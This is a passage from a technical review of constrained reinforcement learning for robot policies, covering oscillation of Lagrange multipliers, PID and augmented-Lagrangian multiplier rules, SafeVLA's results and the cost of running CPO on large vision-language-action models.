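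In mechanical terms, the left-hand side contains inertia, friction and a spring. The spring term pulls the parameters back towards the budget, more strongly the larger the excess. The friction depends on A, the damping matrix. Platt and Barr show its effect by tracking an energy, which with the step size included is

E = ½|dx/dt|² + ½αg²

The energy changes at the rate −(dx/dt)ᵀA(dx/dt). If A is positive definite, meaning that f + λg curves upwards in every direction, any movement in x reduces the energy, and the system settles where the constraint holds, provided it stays bounded. If A is zero, the energy stays constant. If A is negative in the direction x is moving, the swings grow.

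Platt and Barr prove that the method always converges for quadratic programming, where the objective is quadratic and the constraints are piecewise linear. In another of their examples, the network had to recover a pattern of ones and zeros from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, and the method oscillated without damping until they added a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation.

The robot with two routes resembles the linear case. If p is the probability of taking the quick route, the robot's reward is 0.7 + 0.3p and its excess cost is 4p − 1. Both are linear in p, so the damping is zero. A real network computes p from its parameters through a curved function, but the damping still vanishes at the solution. A is then proportional to 4λ − 0.3, which is zero at λ = 0.075, the multiplier that training is meant to reach. This happens because the two routes tie at that multiplier,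 so the Lagrangian is the same for every p.

An entropy bonus, which SafeVLA does not use, would add some curvature. A KL anchor, which penalizes distance from the pretrained policy, may also add some, as discussed in a later section. Clipping and the division by 1 + λ also make Lagrangian PPO deviate from these equations. The equations explain why a run tends to oscillate, but they cannot predict the period.

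### Oscillation in a simulated robot

Stooke and colleagues found the predicted pattern in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which touching hazards adds cost. One of the harder tasks, DoggoButton1, uses a four-legged robot with 12 joints. With the standard multiplier update and a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 also oscillated, and the reward oscillated with the cost. They saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

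They then varied the dual step size on DoggoGoal2, where the same robot has to reach a goal among hazards. Larger steps made the cost swings shorter and smaller until they were no longer visible. This matches the toy model, where the peak excess cost for a given initial shortfall in λ is inversely proportional to the square root of α. But reward also fell. On DoggoButton1, with a dual step size of 0.1, the multiplier jumped between its extremes, so the policy was in effect trained only for reward in one round and only for safety in the next. The next section examines PID control, a standard remedy from control theory that makes the multiplier respond to the current cost and its trend as well as to the accumulated total.

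Better software has not eliminated the problem. OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports that, in runs of 10 million steps on four tasks with five random seeds, Lagrangian PPO often oscillates strongly and reaches more extreme violations than the alternatives. It attributes this to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's initial value and learning rate.

### What makes an overshoot large

A multiplier that starts near zero reaches the right penalty, λ*, only through violations. Under the plain rule, raising λ from zero to λ* takes a total excess of λ*/α, no matter how the policy responds. For λ* = 0.5 and α = 0.035, that is about 14 units, or 14 updates at one unit over budget. Starting at λ* would avoid this excess, but nobody knows λ* in advance. Even a correct guess may not stay correct because, as Stooke and colleagues point out, each round only partly optimizes the policy, and the pressure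 from reward changes as the robot learns.

The timing of the overshoot depends on where training starts. Stooke and colleagues trained from random parameters, and an untrained robot may incur little cost simply because it does little. The multiplier can then stay at zero until the robot becomes capable enough to behave unsafely. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports such a case, in which several agents jointly control a simulated ant. The average cost was zero after 100,000 steps, grew as the agents learned to earn reward, and passed the limit of 25 between 700,000 and 900,000 steps before falling back below it. A pretrained VLA is already competent, and the cost of SafeVLA's model started far above its budget. In such a run, the risk of overshoot comes later, if the multiplier climbs too high, training becomes too cautious, and the multiplier then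 falls too low.

The dual step size matters for the same reason. Convergence proofs have usually required the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy nearly finishes adapting to one λ before λ changes much. Stooke and colleagues observe that a slow multiplier allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. In the toy model, dividing α by 100 lengthens the period tenfold, to about 750 updates, and raises the peak excess from 1.2 to 12.

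The proofs rely on damping that the toy model leaves out, so the two don't conflict. Adding a term −bg to the first equation makes cost settle at a definite level for each λ. The oscillation then stops once α is below b²/4a, which is about 0.003 when b = 0.05. At that step size, the slow multiplier is stable and cost returns to the budget without dipping below it, but the total excess on the way is still large, at about 160 units.

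Noise in the measured cost also makes λ swing, and the noise is severe when costs are rare. The policy in the earlier example has no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 200 in the hundredth. If seven episodes finish in a round, about 93% of rounds record no cost. With a budget of 2, λ drops by 0.07 in each of those rounds. When a round includes the bad episode, the measured average is 28.6 and λ jumps by 0.93, even though the policy has not changed. A longer average would smooth these swings but add the delay described above.

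A policy can also jump between behaviours instead of shifting gradually. Suppose the robot with two routes adapts fully to each new λ, so that it switches route whenever λ crosses 0.075. With α = 0.035 and a budget of 2, training falls into a loop of four rounds:

| Round | λ | Route | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | quick | 5 | +0.105 |
| 2 | 0.175 | careful | 1 | −0.035 |
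| 3 | 0.140 | careful | 1 | −0.035 |
| 4 | 0.105 | careful | 1 | −0.035 |

After the fourth round, λ is back at 0.070. The average cost over the loop is (5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2, which equals the budget, and the robot takes the quick route 25% of the time, which is the optimal share. However, no single round's policy has a cost of 2. A smaller dual step would narrow the swing in λ, but the cost would still jump between 5 and 1.

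### The average and the last checkpoint

The loop satisfies the usual theoretical guarantee. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) explains that guarantees for primal-dual methods typically apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. To use the mixture, a robot would draw one of these policies at random for each episode. Storing 3,660 rounds of checkpoints for a VLA with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up about 51 terabytes. Averaging the parameters into a single network would not be equivalent, because a network with the average of two policies' parameters need not behave like a mixture of them.

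In practice, developers deploy one checkpoint, usually the last or one picked for its test results. In the loop above, the last checkpoint has a one-in-four chance of having a cost of 5, and the guarantee does not rule this out. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) objects that averages hide oscillation and overshoot in the individual policies. It also criticizes proofs that the policy eventually converges, because they allow convergence to be arbitrarily slow, with any amount of overshoot in the meantime.

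With the multi-agent ant, for example, stopping at 800,000 steps would have kept a team of agents that broke the limit, while stopping at a million would have kept one that met it. Testing several checkpoints helps, but if each test is short and the cost is rare, a checkpoint may look safest only by chance.

Benchmark tables can hide the same problem because they often average over the end of a run. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a revised version of their study, Spoor and colleagues trained Lagrangian PPO with ten random seeds per task and averaged the cost over the last 5% of training, or 1.75 million steps. On four navigation tasks with a limit of 25, the averages were 19.9, 25.5, 26.7 and 25.4, so three exceeded the limit, by at most 7%. The average was controlled fairly well, but several of the toy model's cycles could fit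 inside the averaging window without changing it. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.6 on one task to 7.7 on another.

Some methods have guarantees for the final policy. Ding and colleagues add an entropy term to the policy's objective and a quadratic term in λ, and prove that the policy and multiplier then converge together, even if neither updates much more slowly than the other. Tightening the budget slightly in advance can ensure that the final policy stays within the original budget. Lu and colleagues reach a target error ε in a number of policy-gradient evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵, the fastest rate so far for such methods that don't assume the starting situations cover every possible state. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 3,000 times as many evaluations. These proofs cover only problems small enough to list every state in a table, or policies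 that are simple functions of fixed features. Neither case applies to a VLA, so its developers have to rely on measurements.

### SafeVLA's training curves

SafeVLA's evidence on training dynamics comes from curves for the object-finding task. Zhang and colleagues report that cost usually drops below the limit within about a million steps and then stays stable. The success rate climbs quickly during the same period and more slowly afterward. The multiplier rises fast at first but takes much longer to settle, which they attribute to the continuing need to balance safety against performance.

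A simpler explanation is that at least part of λ's early rise may be surplus, which the running total can lose only slowly under either update rule. If the average cost fell in a straight line from the pretrained policy's 13.3 to the budget of 2.32 over a million steps, or about 244 rounds, the plain rule would have raised λ to about 47. With Adam the limit is roughly 8.5. If cost then stayed at 1.85, the trained policy's average on the test set, the plain rule would lower λ by 0.016 per round. Undoing a rise to 47 would take about 2,900 rounds, or 12 million steps, in a run that lasted 15 million.

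If cost stays below the budget while λ is still positive, training has not reached the saddle point. This is not a safety problem, but the penalty may be heavier than the budget requires. A longer run might increase reward by using more of the budget, though cost might exceed it along the way.

The curves are good evidence that the plain method can bring a pretrained robot policy under its budget and keep it there, without the persistent swings seen in DoggoButton1. They cannot rule out fast oscillation, because the toy model's cycle of 75 updates corresponds to about 300,000 steps, or 2% of the run, and smoothing a plot over a longer stretch would erase it.

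One task also can't represent the other two. Applying the 20% rule to FLaRe's test results gives a budget of about 1.4 for picking up an object and 8.7 for finding and then fetching one. The trained policies' average costs were 0.37 and 8.08. Picking up objects leaves most of the budget unused, so the multiplier is unlikely to rise again. The fetching policy ends about 7% below its limit, while the object-finding policy ends about 20% below. A small rise in cost would put the fetching policy over budget, so its curves would be a more demanding test of stability.

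### Overshoot on a physical robot

SafeVLA's training collisions happened in a simulator, so overshooting the cost budget caused no physical damage. An overshoot still wastes computing time, and prolonged excessive caution might damage skills that the pretrained model already had. Otherwise, only the checkpoint that developers deploy matters, and they can discard any unsafe earlier ones.

On a physical robot, each unit of cost is a real event, such as a broken glass. In the toy model's cycle, cost is over budget for 38 updates, and the average excess per episode, summed over those updates, is 29 units. With seven episodes per update, that is about 200 more violations than the budget allows. The updates below budget bring the average back to the budget but do not undo the damage. Stooke and colleagues give wear on a robot's components as one reason to limit cost during learning, so they score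 a training run by adding up only the cost above the limit, with no credit for rounds below it.

Training on real robots may also never reach a steady state. *BEE* (2026) trains VLAs this way while people step in to correct them, and it constrains how far the policy may deviate from the corrected actions. The violation rate settled well above zero because new corrections kept adding situations in which the policy still deviated. Those violations are disagreements with a human, not collisions, but if a robot kept encountering new hazards, the right safety penalty would likewise keep changing, and λ would lag behind it.

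## Do PID control and other multiplier rules fix the problem?

They can, but only with suitable settings, and there is little evidence from large robot models. In 2020, PID control removed most of the oscillation in experiments on small simulated robots. SafeVLA tested it on a robot policy, and the plain multiplier rule did at least as well overall.

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller holds a measured quantity at a target, as in a car's cruise control. The plain multiplier rule uses only the integral part, since λ depends only on the running total of past excess costs. PID control adds a term for the current excess and a term for its latest change.

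### The PID rule

In each round, the algorithm of Stooke and colleagues measures the average cost C and then computes

excess: g = C − d

integral: I ← max(0, I + g)

rise: D = max(0, C − previous C)

multiplier: λ = max(0, K_P g + K_I I + K_D D)

The three gains K_P, K_I and K_D set how strongly λ responds to each term. If K_P and K_D are zero, the λ update is the plain rule with K_I as the dual step size. The policy update stays the same, so the change takes only a few lines of code.

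The table shows three rounds with a budget of 2.32 and gains of 0.84, 0.035 and 0.5. Before the first round, the integral is 10 and the previous cost is 2.92.

| Cost | Excess g | Integral I | Rise D | λ with PID | λ with the plain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 0.4 | 1.43 | 0.385 |
| 2.52 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.392 |
| 2.12 | −0.2 | 11.0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.385 |

In the second row, the cost is falling quickly but is still over budget. The plain rule keeps raising λ, while PID control has already cut λ by more than half.

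The floor under the integral prevents what control engineers call windup. Suppose an untrained robot has no cost for 100 rounds, against a limit of 200. Without the floor, the integral would reach −20,000, and the robot could then exceed the limit by 200 for 100 rounds before the integral returned to zero. The floor under λ keeps the penalty from turning into a bonus when cost is far below the limit, without changing the integral. Neither floor stops the integral from growing too large, and neither does a cap on λ, such as the cap of 100 that Spoor and colleagues set.

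The derivative term also has a floor, so it resists increases in cost without slowing decreases. Stooke and colleagues smooth both added terms because measured costs are noisy. The proportional term uses a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value each round. The derivative term uses a moving average that keeps 90%, and compares the current average with the one from 15 rounds earlier.

### How much damping is enough?

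In the toy model of the previous section, cost moved like a weight on a frictionless spring. With a proportional term, the multiplier's equation becomes

dλ/dt = αg + K_P · dg/dt

and the equation for cost becomes

d²g/dt² + aK_P · dg/dt + aα · g = 0

The middle term is friction. The swings die out faster as K_P rises, until at critical damping the cost returns to budget without dipping below it. This happens at

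K_P = 2√(α/a) = 2√(0.035/0.2) ≈ 0.84

A higher gain lowers the peak further, but the return takes longer. Each run in the table starts as before, with cost at the budget of 2.32 and λ at zero. The correct multiplier λ* is 0.5.

| K_P | Highest cost | Lowest cost afterwards | Updates until cost stays within 0.05 of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.52 | 1.12 | never |
| 0.25 | 3.12 | 2.02 | 110 |
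| 0.84 | 2.76 | stays above 2.32 | 57 |
| 2 | 2.54 | stays above 2.32 | 93 |

Some overshoot remains even with the best gain. Once cost settles at the budget, the proportional term is zero, so the integral term must equal λ*. Reaching that value takes the net excess of about 14 units calculated earlier, whatever the value of K_P. Without damping, every cycle went over budget by 29 units, so critical damping cuts the first overshoot by about half and prevents the rest.

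The full oscillator equation gives a similar result. Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds K_P∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix A. The energy that Platt and Barr tracked then falls by an extra K_P(dg/dt)² per unit of time, so the system loses energy whenever cost is changing. For the robot with two routes, A vanishes at the solution, and the new term supplies the missing damping. However, it does not damp policy changes that leave cost the same.

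The derivative term acts more like added weight. In the toy model, a K_D of 2.5 makes cost rise a third more slowly. Stooke and colleagues describe its effect as predictive but warn that the term may be prone to instability.

Choosing the gain is harder in a real run because a, the speed at which cost responds to λ, is unknown and changes as the robot learns. Delay also narrows the range of workable gains. If every cost measurement were seven rounds old, the toy model would need a K_P of about 0.3 just to stop the swings from growing. Above about 0.9, not far from the supposedly ideal 0.84, the proportional term would produce growing swings of its own.

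Rare, large costs can also make λ jump. In the earlier example of one very costly episode in a hundred, the average cost in the round that includes it is 28.6, against a budget of 2. With a K_P of 0.84, the proportional term alone would raise λ by 22 for that round. Smoothing with the 95% average cuts the jump to about 1.1, but the smoothed value lags by about 19 rounds. In the toy model, this lag removes most of the damping, so the swings shrink by only about half per cycle.

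### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on four Safety Gym tasks, with robots ranging from a simple point to the four-legged Doggo. The policy had two layers of 512 units followed by a recurrent layer, for a total of roughly two to three million parameters. Each round ran 104 simulated robots for 128 steps each, or 13,312 in all. Every run started from random parameters.

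On DoggoButton1, the plain rule had oscillated at all four cost limits. Adding a K_P of 1 damped the oscillations at every limit, and the robot still earned good reward. On DoggoGoal2, K_P values of 0.25 and 1 reduced most oscillations to noise level for dual step sizes above 0.0001. Reward stayed fairly high when the dual step size was below 0.1.

Averaged over four runs per setting, proportional control lowered the total cost above the limit on all four tasks, over a wide range of dual step sizes up to about 0.1. At larger step sizes, the integral term dominated and the advantage disappeared. On DoggoGoal2, proportional control also reached combinations of high reward and low violation that the plain rule did not reach at any step size. Comparing the rules across step sizes gives stronger evidence than comparing them at a single setting, where the plain rule might do worse only because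 the step size suits it poorly.

Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1. In another test, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on one task and from 50 to 100 on another. With the derivative term, cost climbed to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less, which would give someone watching a physical robot more time to intervene.

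The gains also depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is ten times as large, λ and all the gains must also be ten times as large for training to proceed the same way. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that the two have equal weight at λ = 1. On PointGoal1, runs with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10 then behaved almost identically. This correction could help the same gains work across robot tasks, though it does not account for differences in delay or noise.

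### νPI, and why momentum can make things worse

Four years later, Sohrabi and colleagues studied a version without the derivative term, which they call νPI. It keeps a moving average ξ of the excess and sets

ξₜ = νξₜ₋₁ + (1 − ν)gₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λ₀ + κ_p ξₜ + κ_i · (sum of all excesses so far)

with λ floored at zero for a constraint like the cost budget. The constant ν sets how much smoothing there is, and κ_p and κ_i play the roles of K_P and K_I. Stooke and colleagues had already smoothed their proportional term, so the rule itself is not very different. The newer paper mainly adds an explanation of when this type of rule helps.

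Without smoothing, λ changes each round by κ_i gₜ + κ_p(gₜ − gₜ₋₁). If the excess gₜ is growing, λ rises faster than under the plain rule. If the excess is shrinking slowly, λ rises more slowly, and if it is shrinking quickly, λ falls even though cost is still over budget. With κ_p = 0.84 and κ_i = 0.035, λ falls when the excess drops by more than 4% in a round.

Sohrabi and colleagues also prove that two common forms of momentum are special cases of νPI. Ordinary positive momentum corresponds to a negative or, at best, zero κ_p. For example, a step size of 0.035 with the standard form of momentum at 0.9 corresponds to a κ_p of −3.15. A rule with negative κ_p raises λ more when cost is falling and less when it is rising, the opposite of damping. Adam uses a similar running average, so it probably has some of the same problem.

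Their experiments did not involve robots. On the small classification task mentioned earlier, no method reached the right multipliers unless κ_p was at least 1. In another experiment, an image classifier could keep at most 30% of the connections in each layer. The plain rule cut far too many, leaving layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit. With a κ_p of 8, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. Raising κ_p further eventually left the classifier over the limit at the end of training, just as the toy model takes longer to return to budget when the gain is too high.

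On a fairness task without smoothing, the proportional term amplified noise in the measured constraint and made λ unstable. With smoothing at ν = 0.99, the multipliers settled faster than under the plain rule, and training accuracy was 92.4% instead of 89%. The program measured the constraint over the entire training set before each multiplier update. A robot's constraint is estimated from only a handful of recent episodes, so the noise is likely to be worse.

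They suggest tuning by starting with a large κ_p and then trying several values of κ_i around a step size that works for the plain rule. Each trial is a full training run, which takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a VLA.

### The augmented Lagrangian

An older remedy adds a quadratic penalty to the objective:

maximize R − λg − (ρ/2)g²

The gradient of this expression is ∇R − (λ + ρg)∇C, so the effective weight on cost is λ + ρg. This weight rises as soon as cost exceeds the budget, even before λ increases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as instantaneous feedback that compensates for the delayed multiplier. Because a budget is an upper limit, the effective weight can't fall below zero.

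The quadratic penalty also breaks the tie between the robot's two routes at λ = 0.075. The objective becomes

0.775 − (ρ/2)(4p − 1)²

near the solution, which is highest when the robot takes the quick route exactly 25% of the time. The policy now has a reason to settle there.

With the quadratic penalty, the effective weight λ + ρg has the same form as a proportional term plus an integral. When ρ equals K_P and the integral parts match, the quadratic penalty and proportional-integral control follow the same equations in continuous time. Stooke and colleagues consider the penalty less convenient, partly because its damping matrix contains an additional curvature term, ρg∇²g, which may work against the damping. Their own rule contains the same term, because their matrix A includes λ∇²g, and under proportional control λ includes K_P g.

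In practice, the difference is in how programs choose the gains. The classical augmented Lagrangian method finds the best policy for the current λ, then replaces λ with λ + ρg, so ρ is both the proportional gain and the dual step size. If a program instead updates the policy only a little between multiplier updates, a ρ of 0.035 gives just 4% of critical damping in the toy model. A run can therefore be poorly damped even if it uses an augmented Lagrangian.

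*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* also tested APPO, the version of the method that the SafeVLA paper cites. When a network supplied a different multiplier for each situation, APPO reduced oscillation only somewhat and often lowered task performance. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports a more favourable result from applying a quadratic penalty to policies that turn random noise into actions, much as flow-matching VLAs do. Training was stable, and cost met the limit on every task tested.

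### Does it work without careful tuning?

Spoor and colleagues compared proportional-integral control with the plain rule on four navigation tasks with a simple point robot and a cost limit of 25. They set K_P and K_I to 0.0001, left out the derivative term, and used a step size of 0.035 for the plain rule. The table shows the best reward within the limit and the share of training steps that exceeded the limit after cost first reached it, averaged over six random seeds.

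| Task | Reward: plain rule | Reward: PI control | Steps over limit: plain rule | Steps over limit: PI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.76 | never reached the limit | 47.3% | n/a |
| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

PI control gave smoother multipliers on every task, but it was clearly better on only two, and on Goal1 it never got the cost down to the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control is not a plug-and-play method. Their revised study covers eight tasks with two cost limits each, and again no rule is consistently best.

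These results are stronger evidence about the risk of a bad setting than about the value of damping. When K_P equals K_I, the proportional term only counts the latest round's excess a second time, which provides almost no damping. The integral gain was also very small. At 25 units over the limit, it adds 0.0025 to λ per round, so λ takes 400 rounds to reach 1. The multipliers may have been smooth only because they changed slowly, which would also explain the failure on Goal1.

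The study also casts some doubt on whether λ should be perfectly stable. On Button1 and Push1, runs with the plain rule ended with more reward than runs with λ fixed at its best constant value. Spoor and colleagues suggest that the changing multiplier let the robot learn the task first and become safe afterwards. A pretrained VLA can already do much of its task, so it would probably benefit less from an early period of low penalties.

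Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID control still oscillates because it is sensitive to its settings and reacts late. They instead use a more elaborate method from control theory, active disturbance rejection control, which estimates unexpected influences on the cost and counteracts them. Their framework includes the plain and PID rules as special cases. They report up to 74% fewer violations, but that is the best case, and the typical improvement may be much smaller.

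### The three rules in SafeVLA

The most relevant comparison is in SafeVLA, which trained the same robot policy with each of three rules. The table gives the success rate and average cost on the test tasks. The budgets for picking up and fetching are the earlier estimates (20% of FLaRe's test cost), and the real ones may differ somewhat.

| Rule | Find an object (budget 2.32) | Pick up (budget about 1.4) | Find and fetch (budget about 8.7) |
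|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.5% / 1.85 | 92.8% / 0.37 | 63.7% / 8.08 |
| PID | 85.9% / 1.64 | 86.2% / 2.27 | 63.5% / 8.29 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 84.9% / 3.33 | 92.8% / 1.65 | 67.3% / 7.99 |

Only the plain multiplier rule stays within all three budgets. PID control has the lowest cost for finding objects, but it is about 60% over the estimated budget for picking them up. The augmented Lagrangian is 44% over budget for finding objects. It is also slightly over the estimated budget for picking them up, but error in that estimate could mean it is actually within budget. On the fetching task, the augmented Lagrangian has the highest success rate and the lowest cost.

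Many of these differences could be due to chance. Correlation statistics elsewhere in the paper imply a test of about 190 episodes. If the tests in this table were that size, the gap between 86.5% and 85.9% would be about one episode, and the augmented Lagrangian's lead on the fetching task would be well within the range expected from chance. PID control's result for picking up objects is harder to dismiss. Success fell by 6.6 percentage points and cost rose sixfold, so the policy became less safe without performing better. Unsuitable gains or one unlucky training run could explain this, but Zhang and colleagues report neither the gains nor the variation between runs.

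They conclude only that both alternatives can be integrated into their framework, and the table supports that. The table cannot show whether either one reduces oscillation, because it gives only final scores, and a run whose cost swung widely during training could end with the same score as a steady one. The paper's training curves cover only the plain rule on the object-finding task, where cost settled early, so PID control may have had little to improve there.

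### A new rule that hardly changed the multiplier

A better final score does not show that a new multiplier rule caused the improvement. Tetteh and Fleming checked this directly in September 2026, for a rule that was supposed to give λ advance warning of collisions. They used CLIP, a pretrained network that scores how well an image matches a description, to compare each video frame with phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They then added the average score to the excess cost:

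g = (C − d) + η(average warning score − 0.5)

and passed the result to Adam, which updated λ.

On the hardest of three driving settings, the full method cut the share of episodes with more than four times the budgeted cost from 31.6% to 19.4%. The new multiplier term did not cause this drop. Across 8,572 logged rounds from 189 runs, the term never exceeded 0.005, while the ordinary excess had a median size of 15.2. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated λ without the term, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

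The term added to the excess was too small, and Adam reduced its influence further by dividing out the signal's size. In the first round, the term could make a real difference only by changing the sign of the excess, which never happened in these logs. Adam would weaken a proportional term in much the same way, whereas the PID rule sets λ directly from the measured costs. Averaging over a whole round also discards the order of events, so λ would not have reflected the timing of even a perfect collision warning.

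In a matched comparison on a racing task, with three seeds each, the final cost was 40.2 with the term and 40.7 without it, which is consistent with the logs. The improvement in the driving task must have come from something else, such as a reward bonus based on CLIP scores. Less active driving may also explain part of it, since 28.6% of episodes with the full method combined zero cost with very low reward, compared with 5.2% under the ordinary method.

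The policies in this study had only two hidden layers of 64 units and acted on numerical sensor readings instead of images, so the measurements are weak evidence of how λ behaves in a VLA. The check would work for a policy of any size, because λ is one number per round and recalculating it requires only the logged signals. However, the check holds the recorded costs fixed, so finding out how a different λ would have changed the policy requires a second training run, as in the racing comparison.

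## Which constrained algorithms can be run on a model with billions of parameters?

Lagrangian PPO and Constrained GRPO can both be run on models this large. Girgis and colleagues used both to train a three-billion-parameter driving model. Constrained GRPO replaces the critics with comparisons between attempts at the same task. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), an older alternative, calculates λ from scratch at every update instead of keeping a running total that lags behind the cost. CPO is harder to scale because this calculation needs many extra passes through the network.

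### How CPO takes a step

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) limits each update to a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy. It measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. Within this region, CPO looks for the policy with the most reward among those whose predicted cost is within the budget.

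An exact search is impractical for a neural network, so CPO approximates. It treats reward and cost as linear in the parameter change Δθ and the KL divergence as quadratic:

maximize ∇R · Δθ

subject to g + ∇C · Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

Here g is the excess cost C − d, as before, and δ is the size of the trust region. H is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. When both limits bind, the solution has the form

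Δθ = (1/μ) · H⁻¹(∇R − λ∇C)

The number μ scales the step to fit the trust region, and λ is the multiplier on cost. Both are found by solving a small dual problem. With a single cost constraint, the solution has an explicit formula, so computing it takes almost no time once H⁻¹∇R and H⁻¹∇C are known.

Suppose a policy has only two parameters. Raising the first increases reward with a slope of 1 and cost with a slope of 2. Raising the second increases only reward, with a slope of 1. If H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.02, the trust region is a circle with a radius of 0.2.

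| Excess cost g | Step Δθ | λ | Predicted change in cost | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.141, 0.141) | 0 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| −0.1 | (0.050, 0.194) | 0.37 | +0.10 | +0.24 |
| +0.1 | (−0.050, 0.194) | 0.63 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| +0.5 | (−0.200, 0) | recovery step | −0.40 | −0.20 |

In the third row, the policy is over budget, but the step still raises reward by changing the parameter that doesn't affect cost. In the last row, no step inside the trust region can bring the cost back within budget. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest.

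The proposed step may still break a limit because the real functions are curved. CPO therefore ends with a line search, which checks the step against the recorded batch and shortens it until the estimated cost and KL divergence are acceptable.

### What CPO promises, and what breaks the promise

If the current policy is within budget and CPO solves the trust-region problem exactly, the next policy's cost is at most

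d + √(2δ) · γM / (1 − γ)²

where M is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any situation. This bound holds after every update, whereas the usual guarantees for primal-dual training cover only the average over a run. It is very loose, though. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor multiplying M is about 1,400. If the new policy's actions are costlier than average by just 0.01 in one situation, the bound allows 14 units over budget, six times SafeVLA's entire budget for finding an object. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that never breaks the constraint in theory, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

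The practical algorithm does not solve the problem exactly either. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error: CPO estimates everything from a limited sample of episodes, replaces curved functions with linear and quadratic approximations, and multiplies by H⁻¹ only approximately.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on policies with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. In two tasks with a simple point robot, the cost under CPO settled almost exactly at the limit. Primal-dual training often overshot or undershot the limit. In one primal-dual run, a four-legged robot stayed near the limit until it learned to run, at around update 350, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

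Two years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) reported a very different result on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym. The table gives averages over three seeds per task, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1 on both measures.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.240 | 0.026 |
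| Lagrangian method with a trust region | 0.331 | 0.018 |

CPO removed less than half of the excess cost. On the six tasks with the four-legged robot, it exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did, while Lagrangian PPO kept cost down but earned no reward. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's results to its approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 experiments had used to tighten the constraint.

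The type of cost may also matter. When Zhang, Vuong and Ross gave six simulated robots a speed limit, CPO finished within the limit on all six. Speed adds to the cost at every step, while a hazard in Safety Gym adds to it only on contact, so the cost gradient is probably much noisier in Safety Gym. A household robot's collisions are more like hazard contacts than like speed.

### What a CPO update would require from a large VLA

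For a model with seven billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. CPO avoids storing it by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds H⁻¹∇R from a series of products of H with different vectors. Each Fisher-vector product requires roughly as much computation as two ordinary gradients. If the method uses ten products for ∇R and ten for ∇C, one update requires about as much computation as 40 gradients. With SafeVLA's settings, PPO makes four passes over each batch, which is equivalent to four gradients.

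The line search can add up to about ten more forward passes, which together take about as much computation as three gradients. By this rough count, a CPO update needs about eleven times as much network computation as a PPO update. Calculating the products on a tenth of the batch would reduce that to about twice as much, but make H less accurate.

Memory is the other obstacle. The conjugate gradient method stores about four vectors with one entry per parameter, which takes about 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at four bytes per entry. Training fewer parameters shortens these vectors, but computing each matrix-vector product still requires going through the whole network.

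These obstacles don't rule out using CPO on a VLA, but it would take a lot of engineering, and CPO did worse than simpler methods on Safety Gym. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes CPO as more mathematically structured than Lagrangian PPO but more complex to implement. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) state that CPO has no published VLA version and give this as one reason for comparing their VLA safety method with only one earlier training method, SafeVLA.

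### FOCOPS, CUP and CRPO

Three relatives of CPO need only ordinary gradients. FOCOPS, the method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross, first works out the best new policy as if the network could represent any probabilities at all. The answer has a simple form:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp((Aʳ − λAᶜ)/τ)

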